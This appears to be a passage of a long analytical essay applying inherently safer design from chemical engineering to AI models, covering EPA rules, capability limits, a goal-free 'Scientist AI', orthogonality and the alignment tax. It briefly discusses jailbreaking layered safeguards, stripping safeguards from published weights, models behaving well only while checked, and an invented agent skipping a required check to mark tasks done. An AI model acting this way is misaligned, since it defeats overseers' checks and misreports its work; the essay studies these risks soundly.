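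EPA has drawn two different conclusions from this experience. When it removed a national requirement in 2019, it argued that places with such programmes did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. The second reading is more convincing, because if a rule cut accidents from 1.5 a year to 1, the total over ten years would fall from about 15 to 10, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The data are therefore too sparse to establish whether the rules worked.

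The national requirement to consider safer alternatives has changed with each administration. A 2017 rule required paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturers to analyse such alternatives and document whether they were practicable. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule*, most of the rule's key provisions never went into effect. A 2019 rule rescinded the requirement, and a 2024 rule restored it in a stronger form, with compliance due by 10 May 2027.

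Under the 2024 rule, refineries and chemical manufacturers in the strictest tier of EPA's programme must evaluate safer alternatives. About 660 of them must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable and put at least one safety measure in place. These are sites within a mile of another such site, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride for alkylation, and sites that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard review. The measure can be an inherently safer design, a passive safeguard, or a combination of active and procedural safeguards that reduces risk at least as much as a passive one. A company can therefore comply without removing any hazard. This flexibility makes the boundary problem less important, but a company that chooses the combination must still show that it reduces risk by the required amount.

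In February 2026, EPA proposed to drop these requirements for existing plants and to keep only the initial evaluation, for new processes. That would direct the analysis to the stage at which changes are cheapest. EPA's case for exempting existing plants rests mainly on cost and on the accident record:

- **Cost.** Carrying out the safety measures would cost about $169 million a year, and accidents at the affected sites cost an average of $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The measures would have to prevent about 60% of those losses to pay for themselves, or 75% once the cost of the analyses is included. EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would. But its accident figures leave out some kinds of damage, and an average over ten years cannot include a disaster that has not yet happened.
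- **Accident record.** Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before companies had to comply with the 2024 rule. EPA adds that most accidents with effects beyond the site happened at facilities outside the group of about 660. That group had 91 of the 335 such accidents, or 27%, but it made up only about 6% of registered facilities. Its rate per facility was therefore about six times that of the rest. Part of the gap exists because a recent accident is one of the ways into the group, but the figures still suggest that the 2024 rule was aimed at the more dangerous sites.

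EPA would instead inspect plants that have had accidents and could demand safer technology through enforcement. This spares companies with good records, but EPA would be acting after an accident, whereas Kletz wanted designers to reduce the hazard beforehand. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the proposal, counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths since 2004 at facilities in EPA's programme (*Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, 2026).

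The proposal drew about 31,000 comments before the comment period closed in May, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, which expected a final rule in late 2026. In late September, Earthjustice still described the changes as proposed. The 2024 rule applies until a final rule replaces it, and the new rule may also be challenged in court. The law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that industry, state governments or environmental groups have challenged each new version, and that most of those cases are pending but dormant.

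## Applying inherently safer design to AI models

Carried over to language models, Kletz's case for removing hazards becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Safeguards that developers add to a capable model can fail.
2. A hazard that is absent cannot cause harm.
3. Post-training leaves the hazard in place.
4. Developers could remove the hazard by changing how they make the model.

If all four are true, developers should look for a different way to make the model before relying on later training and filters to control it.

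### The four premises

Few people dispute that safeguards can fail. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, points out in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that nobody has yet made a language model that users cannot "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its restrictions. Unlike most plants, models also face people who deliberately look for their weak points.

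Suppose three safeguards each stop 99% of dangerous requests and fail independently. A random dangerous request gets past all three one time in a million. But an attacker who can tell which safeguard stopped a request can work on them one at a time. Each takes about 100 attempts to beat, so all three take about 300, provided the tricks still work when combined. Model safeguards can be easier to fix than valves, because a developer who runs the model on its own servers can correct a faulty filter for every user at once.

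The second premise is true by definition, but a hazard is harder to keep out of a model than out of a plant. A factory that stores no phosgene cannot leak it from storage, but a model that was not trained on a paper about a dangerous pathogen might still infer part of its contents from general biology. The model might also find the paper with a search tool, or a user might paste it into the conversation. The premise also covers only the hazard that the developer removed. CFCs, for example, were nonflammable and had low toxicity, but they damaged the ozone layer.

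The premise that post-training leaves the hazard in place is mostly right when the hazard is dangerous knowledge, because a model that has learned to refuse a question can usually still answer it. Anthropic therefore tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to estimate the model's maximum ability. When the hazard is a tendency to deceive or cheat, post-training is meant to change the tendency itself, and experiments have to show how far it succeeds. The premise also overlooks the hazards that post-training can create. Reinforcement learning now produces much of a model's skill, so this stage can be more like adding another reactor to a plant than fitting a relief valve.

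The fourth premise is the least certain. A chemist can look up the temperature at which a solvent catches fire and choose one that doesn't burn, but no reference book lists the documents or rewards that make a model deceptive. Developers can train two models that differ in one respect and compare them, but the cost limits how often they can do this with large models. Most such experiments therefore use small models, and the results may not hold for large ones.

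The argument therefore supports a preference that, like CCPS's definition, depends on the hazard and on the available alternatives.

### What the hazard in a model is

At least three properties of a language model could count as hazards in the engineers' sense.

Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more contagious, most resembles a stock of toxic chemicals. It has a fairly clear source in particular documents, and many users would never notice its removal. It matters most when someone wants to misuse the model. The main difficulty is that the same knowledge can be useful, since a vaccine researcher may ask about the same virus as a terrorist.

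Bad dispositions are tendencies such as deceiving users, cheating on tests or resisting correction. They matter even when every user means well, because the model itself does the harm. They are like unwanted by-products of a chemical process, and removing one need not reduce the model's useful abilities. Unlike a by-product, which chemical analysis can detect, a disposition shows up only in behaviour, so a model that behaves well in every test might still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested.

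The third candidate is general capability. A model that can plan, write software and persuade people can do great damage, whatever it knows about viruses. As Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman warn that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, the hazard is the product, because a general assistant has to be able to solve problems that its makers did not foresee, just as petrol has to burn to be useful.

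| Hazard | Closest chemical parallel | Can a developer remove it completely? | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | A stock of a toxic intermediate | Perhaps, in a narrow field | Legitimate uses of that knowledge |
| Bad dispositions | An unwanted by-product | In principle, but absence is hard to confirm | Little or nothing |
| General capability | The flammability of petrol | Only by not building the model | The reason for having the model |

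Designed-in safety can eliminate the hazards from dangerous knowledge and bad dispositions, an approach CCPS calls first-order design. For general capability, it can only reduce the hazard or make an accident less likely, which is second-order design.

The hazards also interact. A model that tends to deceive does little harm if it can barely write a sentence. A very capable model with good dispositions may still help a user who lies about why he wants information. A developer who reduces either a model's capability or its harmful tendencies therefore reduces some risks and leaves others almost unchanged, so anyone who calls a model "safe by design" needs to specify which hazard they mean.

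### Three tests of "designed in"

People use "designed in" to mean at least three different things, and each can serve as a test of a safety measure.

- **Absence.** The model does not have the hazard. It is not enough that something blocks or discourages its use.
- **Inseparability.** Nobody can take the safety away without also losing capability. This adapts Johnson's requirement that inherently safer designs reduce hazards "permanently and inseparably".
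- **Timing.** The developer built the safety in early, during pretraining or before it.

Researchers can measure how separable a model's safety is from its abilities by training the model to drop the safe behaviour. They record how much data and computing this takes and how far the model's scores fall on ordinary tasks. If a hundred examples are enough and the scores barely move, the safety was separable. Anthropic's helpful-only model shows that a developer can have nearly all of a model's abilities without its safeguards.

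Five examples show that a measure can pass one of the tests and fail the others. In the fourth, which is hypothetical, a model learns late in training to check its own work and admit its mistakes, and the checking also makes its answers more accurate.

| Measure | Absence | Inseparability | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing papers on dangerous pathogens from the pretraining corpus | Yes, if the model cannot work out or look up the contents | No, because further training could put the knowledge back | Yes |
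| Adding stories about well-behaved assistants to the corpus | Not for knowledge; possibly for bad dispositions | Unknown until someone tries to train the behaviour away | Yes |
| Unlearning, if it works | Yes | No, because further training could put the knowledge back | No |
| A late-learned habit of checking work and admitting mistakes | Partly | Yes, because accuracy falls without it | No |
| A classifier that blocks dangerous exchanges | No | No | No |

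Timing is the easiest test to apply but the least informative, because it shows only when the developer acted, not what the action changed. Timing matters in chemical engineering because early changes cost less and can be more fundamental. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same is true of language models.

How much inseparability matters depends on who has the model. If a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders cannot switch off its classifiers, so a separable safeguard may hold for years. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone with enough computing power can remove a separable safeguard by retraining the model. The absence of a hazard helps in both cases, but it is permanent only if the hazard is difficult to add back.

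### Minimise: limits on capability

Developers can minimise a model's dangerous knowledge by keeping dangerous documents out of the training data. They can also minimise general capability by building less capable models than they could, or by building them later. Leading companies publicly proposed something close to this in late 2026.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far "superintelligence", meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold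 to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Any such limit needs a measure, and Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own figures, although competitors can use them to see where OpenAI stands. He argued that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

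Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the safeguards are hard to demonstrate, because a limit that rises only when a company meets a difficult condition can stay in place for a long time. But without a specified limit or an inspector, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complying.

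Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but wrote that a complete scheme would have to mitigate its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not measure what that stage adds to a model.

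Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the two models as equals. Lorica also summarises two of Anthropic's warnings. The first is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The second is that companies could use the time under the limit to find better ways to train, and might then advance faster than before when the limit rose.

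A company that cannot lower its model's perplexity could put its computing power into reinforcement learning instead, where a model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. This would resemble the way thresholds for chemical stocks can move danger from factories onto the roads. The limit on perplexity might then slow the growth of capability and make bad dispositions more likely.

Gaming the measure takes little ingenuity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. Suppose 1% of tokens contain the letter and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion, a loss of 20.7. If its loss on everything else is 1.5, its average loss is

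0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 1.69

and its perplexity rises from about 4.5 to 5.4. On paper it has become a fifth worse, but it can still prove theorems and write most software.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development, and would accept it as one part of a larger scheme. They point out that a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They also list four problems that Pachocki himself acknowledged: perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it isn't tied to tests that a company could act on, it doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

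Anthropic limited timing instead of a measured level. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. As Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Amodei said the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment. He said it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

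Neither company's plan is minimisation in Kletz's sense. He wanted a plant that never needed more than a small inventory. Altman and Brockman would let capability grow whenever the safeguards seemed good enough, and Amodei would delay a model while engineers built better safeguards, then go ahead with it. Both plans eventually rely on layers of protection for safety, and the limit controls how much those layers have to contain at any one time. That is still valuable if safety research needs time, but it does not reduce the concern behind the argument's first premise, that safeguards can fail.

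### Substitute: a predictor without goals

The most developed proposal for substituting a different kind of AI is in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. They argue that the danger comes from agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals. They propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to achieve anything in it.

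The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a system has to estimate the probability that a new drug lowers blood pressure in a certain group of patients. It has two theories of how the drug works, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the drug has a 90% chance of working in this group under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A system that considered only the more likely theory would answer 0.9 and be overconfident.

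An ordinary base model also predicts without being given a task, but it predicts what people would write, including their mistakes, flattery and attempts to persuade. A Scientist AI is supposed to treat a written claim as evidence that somebody made it, and to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

The substitution addresses bad dispositions, since a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone, but it does not remove dangerous knowledge. An honest predictor would answer a question about pathogens accurately, so its developer would still need safeguards against misuse.

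The most common objection is commercial. Customers want AI to book the trip, fix the software or run the experiment, and a system that only answers questions leaves that work to them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents will also become more intelligent than passive tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to spend time on. Scientists likewise decide what to observe next. If Branwen is right, a Scientist AI would be like the silica gel in Kletz's helium purifier, which could not explode but worked less efficiently, and competition would favour the more dangerous agents.

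Separability is a more serious problem for the claim that the design is inherently safe. A programmer could ask the predictor which action would most probably achieve a goal, carry out the action, report the result and ask again. A few lines of code would automate this loop and make the predictor part of an agent. The model as built would lack the hazard, but anyone with access could add it without losing any capability.

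Predictions can also change what they predict. If many people trust a system that forecasts a run on a bank, the forecast may cause the run. A system rewarded for forecasts that came true could learn to choose self-fulfilling ones, and so end up influencing the world. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by training the system to match the probabilities that follow from its theories and the data, without rewarding it for what happens after it answers. The design alone cannot establish whether a very capable system trained this way would stay free of goals.

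Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. This may be the easiest use to adopt, because companies could keep their agents. In engineering terms, however, it is no longer a substitution, because the agent and its hazards remain. The Scientist AI becomes an active layer of protection, possibly a better one than a classifier built from the same kind of model as the agent.

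### Moderate: a milder form

One way to moderate a model's hazards is to specialise it. A company that wants to check software for faults could use a model trained mainly on code and technical manuals, with little training in virology or persuasion. The company would lose any coding skill that broader training adds, and the model would still be hazardous because its ability to find software faults would be just as useful to an attacker.

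Developers can also choose the form in which a model reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can read. One reader who replied to Byrnes's post feared that energy costs will push developers towards systems that reason in numerical representations, which are more efficient but very hard for people to follow. A developer who kept to written language would accept a less efficient process in order to keep a milder one. Written reasoning does not pass the absence test for any hazard, since a model can write down a harmful plan as easily as a harmless one. It does make the model's reasoning easier to monitor, which is a layer of protection.

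### Simplify: models that people can understand

Attempts to apply inherently safe design to machine learning began before chatbots. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) looked for machine learning equivalents of four general strategies from the engineering literature. He defined safety as reducing both risk, where the probabilities of harm are known, and epistemic uncertainty, where they are not. Ordinary training minimises average error on the available data, so it deals with risk but not with the possibility that the world will differ from the data.

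| Strategy | Engineering example | Equivalent in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret; only causal features as inputs |
| Safety reserves | A beam stronger than its load requires | Training that limits the worst-case error as well as the average |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to predict and passes the case to a person |
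| Procedural safeguards | Training and warning signs | Audits, open data and interfaces that guide the user |

For Varshney, the hazard was a quirk in the training data that a complex model picks up without anyone noticing. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues had described models that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals gave those patients intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. In an interpretable model, a doctor can see the rule and delete it. If the developers admit only features that cause the outcome in the way the model assumes, the model never learns the rule.

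Varshney accepted that such models may be less accurate on data like their training data. He thought the loss worthwhile in what he called Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, where mistakes are serious and data often scarce. In Type B applications, such as choosing the top story on a news site, mistakes do little harm and data is plentiful, so minimising average error is enough.

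In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a longer version of the work, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) argued that explaining a complex model afterwards does not count as inherently safe design. The explanation is not the rule the model uses, so a doctor who deletes a rule from the explanation does not change the model.

AI development has since moved in the opposite direction. A large language model has billions of parameters and no list of features from which a developer could remove the non-causal ones. Pachocki describes the training process that gives modern AI its intelligence as simpler but less interpretable than the methods built on top of it. The division between types of application no longer holds either, since the same chatbot may suggest a recipe to one user and interpret a blood test for another. Most interpretability research now examines finished models to find out how they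 work. This may reveal faults, but by Varshney and Alemzadeh's standard it is inspection rather than inherently safe design.

A few researchers have tried to build the transparency in. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the parameters had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They could then trace the small circuits the models used for simple tasks. Sparser models were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters remained a challenge. The smaller Olmo 3 has 7 billion parameters, so the method was still far from producing a useful assistant. Varshney expected this trade-off, and it is much steeper for language than for hospital records.

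### Can anyone write the specification?

Many disagreements about the analogy stem from different views of how much AI resembles anything engineers know how to make safe. Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, complained in 2021 that researchers who worried about AI catastrophe had rejected the safety practices of other professions. In 2022 he called for a proper specification of how AI systems should behave, with "hundreds of pages of documentation" covering particular applications and acceptable error rates.

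In a post written partly as a reply, Byrnes explains that engineers who build equipment that must work the first time know exactly what it should do and under what conditions. They understand it well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they check those predictions against detailed measurements from many tests. His former colleagues knew what quantity a sensor had to report, how many milliseconds apart the reports had to be, and how much noise was acceptable. One of their instruments worked when it first entered the Sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it beforehand.

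Byrnes then imagines that the owner of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a capable person can do, tells it to found and run a company as successful as Amazon. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written a specification for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would be valuable because it could do things its makers had not thought of, so they could not specify its actions in advance.

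Byrnes argues that a clever AGI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it obeys only the letter, so specifying what it must not do isn't enough. If it reliably obeys the spirit, a single item, "Don't do bad things", could replace a 300-page list. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee either kind of obedience.

Byrnes still thinks engineering can help. An AGI that could permanently entrench its own power would have to behave well the first time it had the chance, and rigorous engineering is the only way he knows to get a new system right the first time. The specification would presumably have to describe the AGI's motives instead of its actions, and he admits that he doesn't know how to write it.

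Readers raised two good points against Byrnes. One noted that AI companies already write very long specifications of how their chatbots should respond to medical questions, requests for weapons and much else, and that this makes up a large part of current safety work. Another suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that a car could be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at once on a wet road at high speed. Powerful AI would change the conditions in which it operated, so reliability in familiar conditions wouldn't establish that it was robust in new ones.

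Byrnes's objection applies more strongly to some hazards than to others. Inherently safer design is attractive partly because it requires less foresight than Achiam's specification. A smaller chemical inventory limits a leak whatever causes it, and a developer can likewise leave pathogen papers out of a corpus without predicting who would have misused them or how. But developers who want to remove a bad disposition need a specification almost as much as before, because they have to define the disposition and recognise it in situations nobody has seen.

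### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, offers a different criticism. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisations around it, and not of any component. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI, beginning with her claim that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safety.

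His example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a fairness test. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and use the predictions at their own discretion, no change to the model can stop them from making more arrests there or keep those arrests out of the data for the next version.

Leveson also defines a hazard differently from chemical engineers, as a state of the system that, together with the worst conditions in its environment, will lead to an accident. A store of chlorine would be part of such a state, and so would a missing alarm or an exhausted operator. Under this definition, an AI model's knowledge of viruses is hazardous only in some settings. It might be useful in a vaccine laboratory that checks who has access, but dangerous in a free chatbot.

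Dobbe illustrates the difference with a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla running on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged mistakes by both drivers, but also found that Autopilot could not identify a lorry crossing its path and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. A better vision system would help, but Dobbe gives another option, which is to let the system operate only where its errors cannot create a hazardous condition, removing the hazard without changing the component that failed.

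Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, reached a similar view after a workshop on Leveson's methods. He advised people to build safe systems instead of waiting for AI to be safe.

Leveson also wants to design hazards out, so her view is compatible with inherently safer design, but it widens the choice of where to do so. A bank that uses a model to answer customers can remove the danger of fraudulent transfers by giving the model no means to make transfers, however it was trained. Dobbe recommends drawing the boundary of the system around conditions that the designer can partly control, which limits how far AI developers can take this approach. A company that publishes a model's parameters has almost no control over how people use it, and a thief who steals the parameters leaves the surrounding safeguards behind. In these cases, safety has to depend mostly on the properties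 of the model itself.

### Diverse layers

Many safety researchers doubt that any one method will be enough, however early a developer applies it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem and that safety will require defence in depth, with substantial work before and after a model's release. Reis and Cava (2026) argued for diverse layers of defence.

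Diversity among alignment techniques matters for the same reason that separate power supplies matter in a chemical plant. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques across seven ways they could fail, to find out how much their failures overlap. If all seven failed under the same conditions, using them together would protect no better than using one.

The choice between designed-in and added safety then depends on whether the measures would fail for the same reasons. Refusal training may fail when a request is unlike its training examples. A classifier may fail when a user encodes a request, and the same encoding could also defeat refusal training. Leaving dangerous documents out of the training corpus fails for a different reason, when somebody supplies the missing information. A developer who already has refusal training and a classifier may therefore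 gain more from filtering the corpus than from adding another classifier.

The most worrying common cause of failure is a model that behaves well only while it expects to be checked. It could pass every behavioural test and appear to have learned from every correction, so all the safeguards that depend on those tests would fail together. But it still could not use knowledge it had never acquired and could not obtain.

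## What it means to separate alignment from capability

People who call alignment and capability "separable" may mean any of three things:

- **In concept:** a system could combine any level of capability with any goals.
- **In cost:** a developer can make a system aligned without giving up capability.
- **In measurement:** alignment scores do not simply rise or fall with capability scores.

Two qualities can be separable in one sense but not in another, as speed and braking are in cars. A fast car can have good or bad brakes, so the two are separable in concept. But they are not separable in cost, because a manufacturer with a fixed budget who spends more on brakes has less to spend on the engine. Across all the cars on sale, the fastest probably have the best brakes, because expensive cars have both better engines and better brakes. Someone who looked only at test results might conclude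 that speed and braking improve together, although at any given price improving one means giving up some of the other.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he treated intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and "final goal" to mean something a system pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

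The main argument is that planning works in much the same way whatever the plan is for. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, imagines that aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. A system that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without the payment. It would not need to be curious about science to pursue it, since it could see that science leads to more paperclips.

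Bostrom argues that understanding a moral truth need not motivate anyone to act on it. This is his reply to the objection that a truly intelligent being would realise that paperclips are pointless. Even if philosophers call a being that understands this and makes paperclips anyway irrational, it could still plan well and have a great deal of power. The thesis is therefore a reason not to expect good conduct to come automatically with capability.

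The orthogonality thesis does not show that a developer can train a system's intelligence and goals separately. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal might be hard even for someone who knew how to build one. Yudkowsky similarly claims only that at least one suitable design exists, and denies that the thesis holds for every way of constructing an agent. Even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, the available training methods may change both together.

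Training a language model may teach skill and conduct together, because a single document can contain both. If an engineer explains how she fixed a bug and admits that she caused it, her account contains a lesson about code and an example of honesty. A developer who wanted to teach the coding without the honesty would have to find other data, and only experiments can establish how well that works. A comment on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that goals at an "acute" angle to capability are easy to build in, while goals at right angles to it are hard.

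Alignment also requires some capability, because a model that cannot understand an instruction cannot try to follow its spirit. Bostrom allows for this when he notes that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations.

Critics of the thesis mostly attack a stronger claim about the systems people are likely to build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation of intelligence and values highly unrealistic, because the two evolved together in living things, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that the separation is logically possible but argues that competition favours agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open.

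Both arguments could be right without making alignment any easier. An AI that valued its own survival and growth would have values closely tied to its intelligence, but might still be very dangerous. Defenders of orthogonality can overreach too. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises one defender for refuting only the claim that all superintelligences designed by people would share a small set of goals, which leaves open the possibility that some goals are far more likely than others.

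### The alignment tax

Separability in cost is about what a developer gives up. The alignment tax is the difference in capability between an unaligned and an aligned system that cost the same:

alignment tax(B) = C_unaligned(B) − C_aligned(B)

Here B is the budget, and each C is the capability of the model that the budget buys. If $100 million buys an unaligned model that completes 80% of a set of tasks or an aligned one that completes 76%, the tax is 4 percentage points. The budget should include the cost of running the model. An agent that considers the ethical consequences of each action, as well as whether the action will work, takes slightly longer to act, so it incurs a small tax each time.

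An alignment tax of zero would not prove the orthogonality thesis. If every highly intelligent system inevitably acquired good goals, alignment would require no extra work or loss of capability, but the thesis would be false because a capable, misaligned system would be impossible.

Researchers at AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, argued in 2024 that the tax can be negative, meaning that alignment makes a system more capable. Their main example was RLHF, which made models less likely to produce toxic or dangerous answers. Companies adopted it widely because it also made the models better at tasks and conversation. Another example was rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The researchers also hoped that an AI built to take people's interests into account would cooperate with them better.

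The argument from AE Studio's researchers is partly strategic. Companies are under great commercial pressure to build more capable AI, so they may pass over a safety technique that puts them at a disadvantage. If a technique also improved capability, even a company with no interest in safety would have to adopt it to keep up. The researchers therefore preferred a negative alignment tax to a tax of zero. They presented their existing examples only as early proofs of concept and accepted that some trade-offs would remain.

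Whether the tax can be negative depends partly on what "unaligned" means. A developer who cares only about capability can use any technique, including one invented for safety. If C_unaligned is the capability of the best model this developer could build, it is at least as high as C_aligned, so the tax cannot be negative. The tax can be negative only if C_unaligned is the capability of a weaker model, such as the aligned model before the technique was applied.

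That weaker comparison can also combine the effects of several changes. GPT-4 was far more useful after post-training than its base model, but post-training taught it both to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones. The whole gain may have come from learning to answer, and learning to refuse may have made the model slightly less useful.

A more serious reply is that a technique may make AI more useful while leaving safe advanced AI harder to build than unsafe advanced AI. Suppose unsafe advanced AI is ten years of work away and safe advanced AI is fifteen. A technique that shortens both timelines by two years raises capability, but safe AI still arrives five years after unsafe AI, and everyone has two years less to prepare.

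AE Studio's researchers accepted this distinction. They said they welcomed capability gains from alignment research only when a technique inherently improves both alignment and capability, so that the best way to build a capable system is also a way to build an aligned one. Such a technique would pass the inseparability test, because a company could not remove the alignment and keep the capability gain. RLHF does not clearly pass it, since a developer can ask raters to reward helpfulness alone.

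### A better model with a smaller safety margin

A technique that improves both alignment and capability can still leave people less safe, because a more capable model may need to be better aligned to be as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

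In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent sometimes skips a check it knows the company requires, so it can mark a task as finished. The company can tolerate an average loss of $2 per task. A new training technique makes the agent more capable at no extra cost and halves how often it skips the check. Because the agent is more capable, the company also trusts it with larger payments.

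| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful actions | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 2,000 tasks |
| Damage from each | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Average loss per task | $1 | $5 |
| Highest tolerable rate of harmful actions | 1 in 500 tasks | 1 in 5,000 tasks |
| Safety margin (tolerable rate ÷ actual rate) | 2 | 0.4 |

The technique has an alignment tax of minus 20 percentage points, and the agent's conduct has improved by any ordinary measure. But the margin has fallen from 2 to 0.4, and below 1 the company loses more than it can tolerate.

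The technique halves the rate of harmful actions, so the margin shrinks only if the potential damage from each one more than doubles. If that damage had been $1,500, the margin would have risen to about 2.7. The company could limit the new agent to small payments, which would raise the margin to 4 but give up much of the benefit. A developer has less control when the danger comes from something the model can now do for anyone who asks.

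### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to test whether alignment can be measured separately from capability. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. A company could do this without lying if its safety test actually measured capability. Ren and colleagues checked whether safety tests had this problem in four steps.

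1. **Score the models.** They ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. **Put the benchmarks on one scale.** They adjusted each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.
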